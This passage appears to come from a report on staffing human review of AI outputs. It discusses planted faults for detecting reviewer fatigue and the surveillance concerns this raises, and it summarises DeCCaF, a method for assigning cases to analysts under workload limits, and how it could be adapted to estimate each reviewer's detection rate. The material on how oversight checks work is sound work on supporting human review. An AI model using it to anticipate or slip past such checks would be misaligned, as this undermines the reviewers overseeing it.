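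Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted faults as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend regular practice without AI help. They propose watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure.

### Matching outputs to reviewers

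A team can also use differences between reviewers to decide who checks what. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning fraud alerts. A model predicts how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly, based on the case's features and the analyst's identity. A solver then assigns a batch of cases to maximise the expected number of correct decisions while keeping each analyst within a separate workload limit. Training can give more weight to costly errors.

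In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. It stays within workload limits but, unlike FALCON, assumes that analysts don't become less accurate as they work.

The method needs only one analyst's decision per case, but it also needs the right answer for each training case. A review team usually has only the reviewer's verdict, so it would have to get the right answers from planted faults and double reviews, which would be scarce. With ten reviewers, three types and ten planted faults a day, each combination of reviewer and type gets one planted fault every three days. Estimating all thirty detection rates separately would take months, so it is more practical to use a joint model like DeCCaF's, which uses data on one reviewer to help estimate the rates for others.
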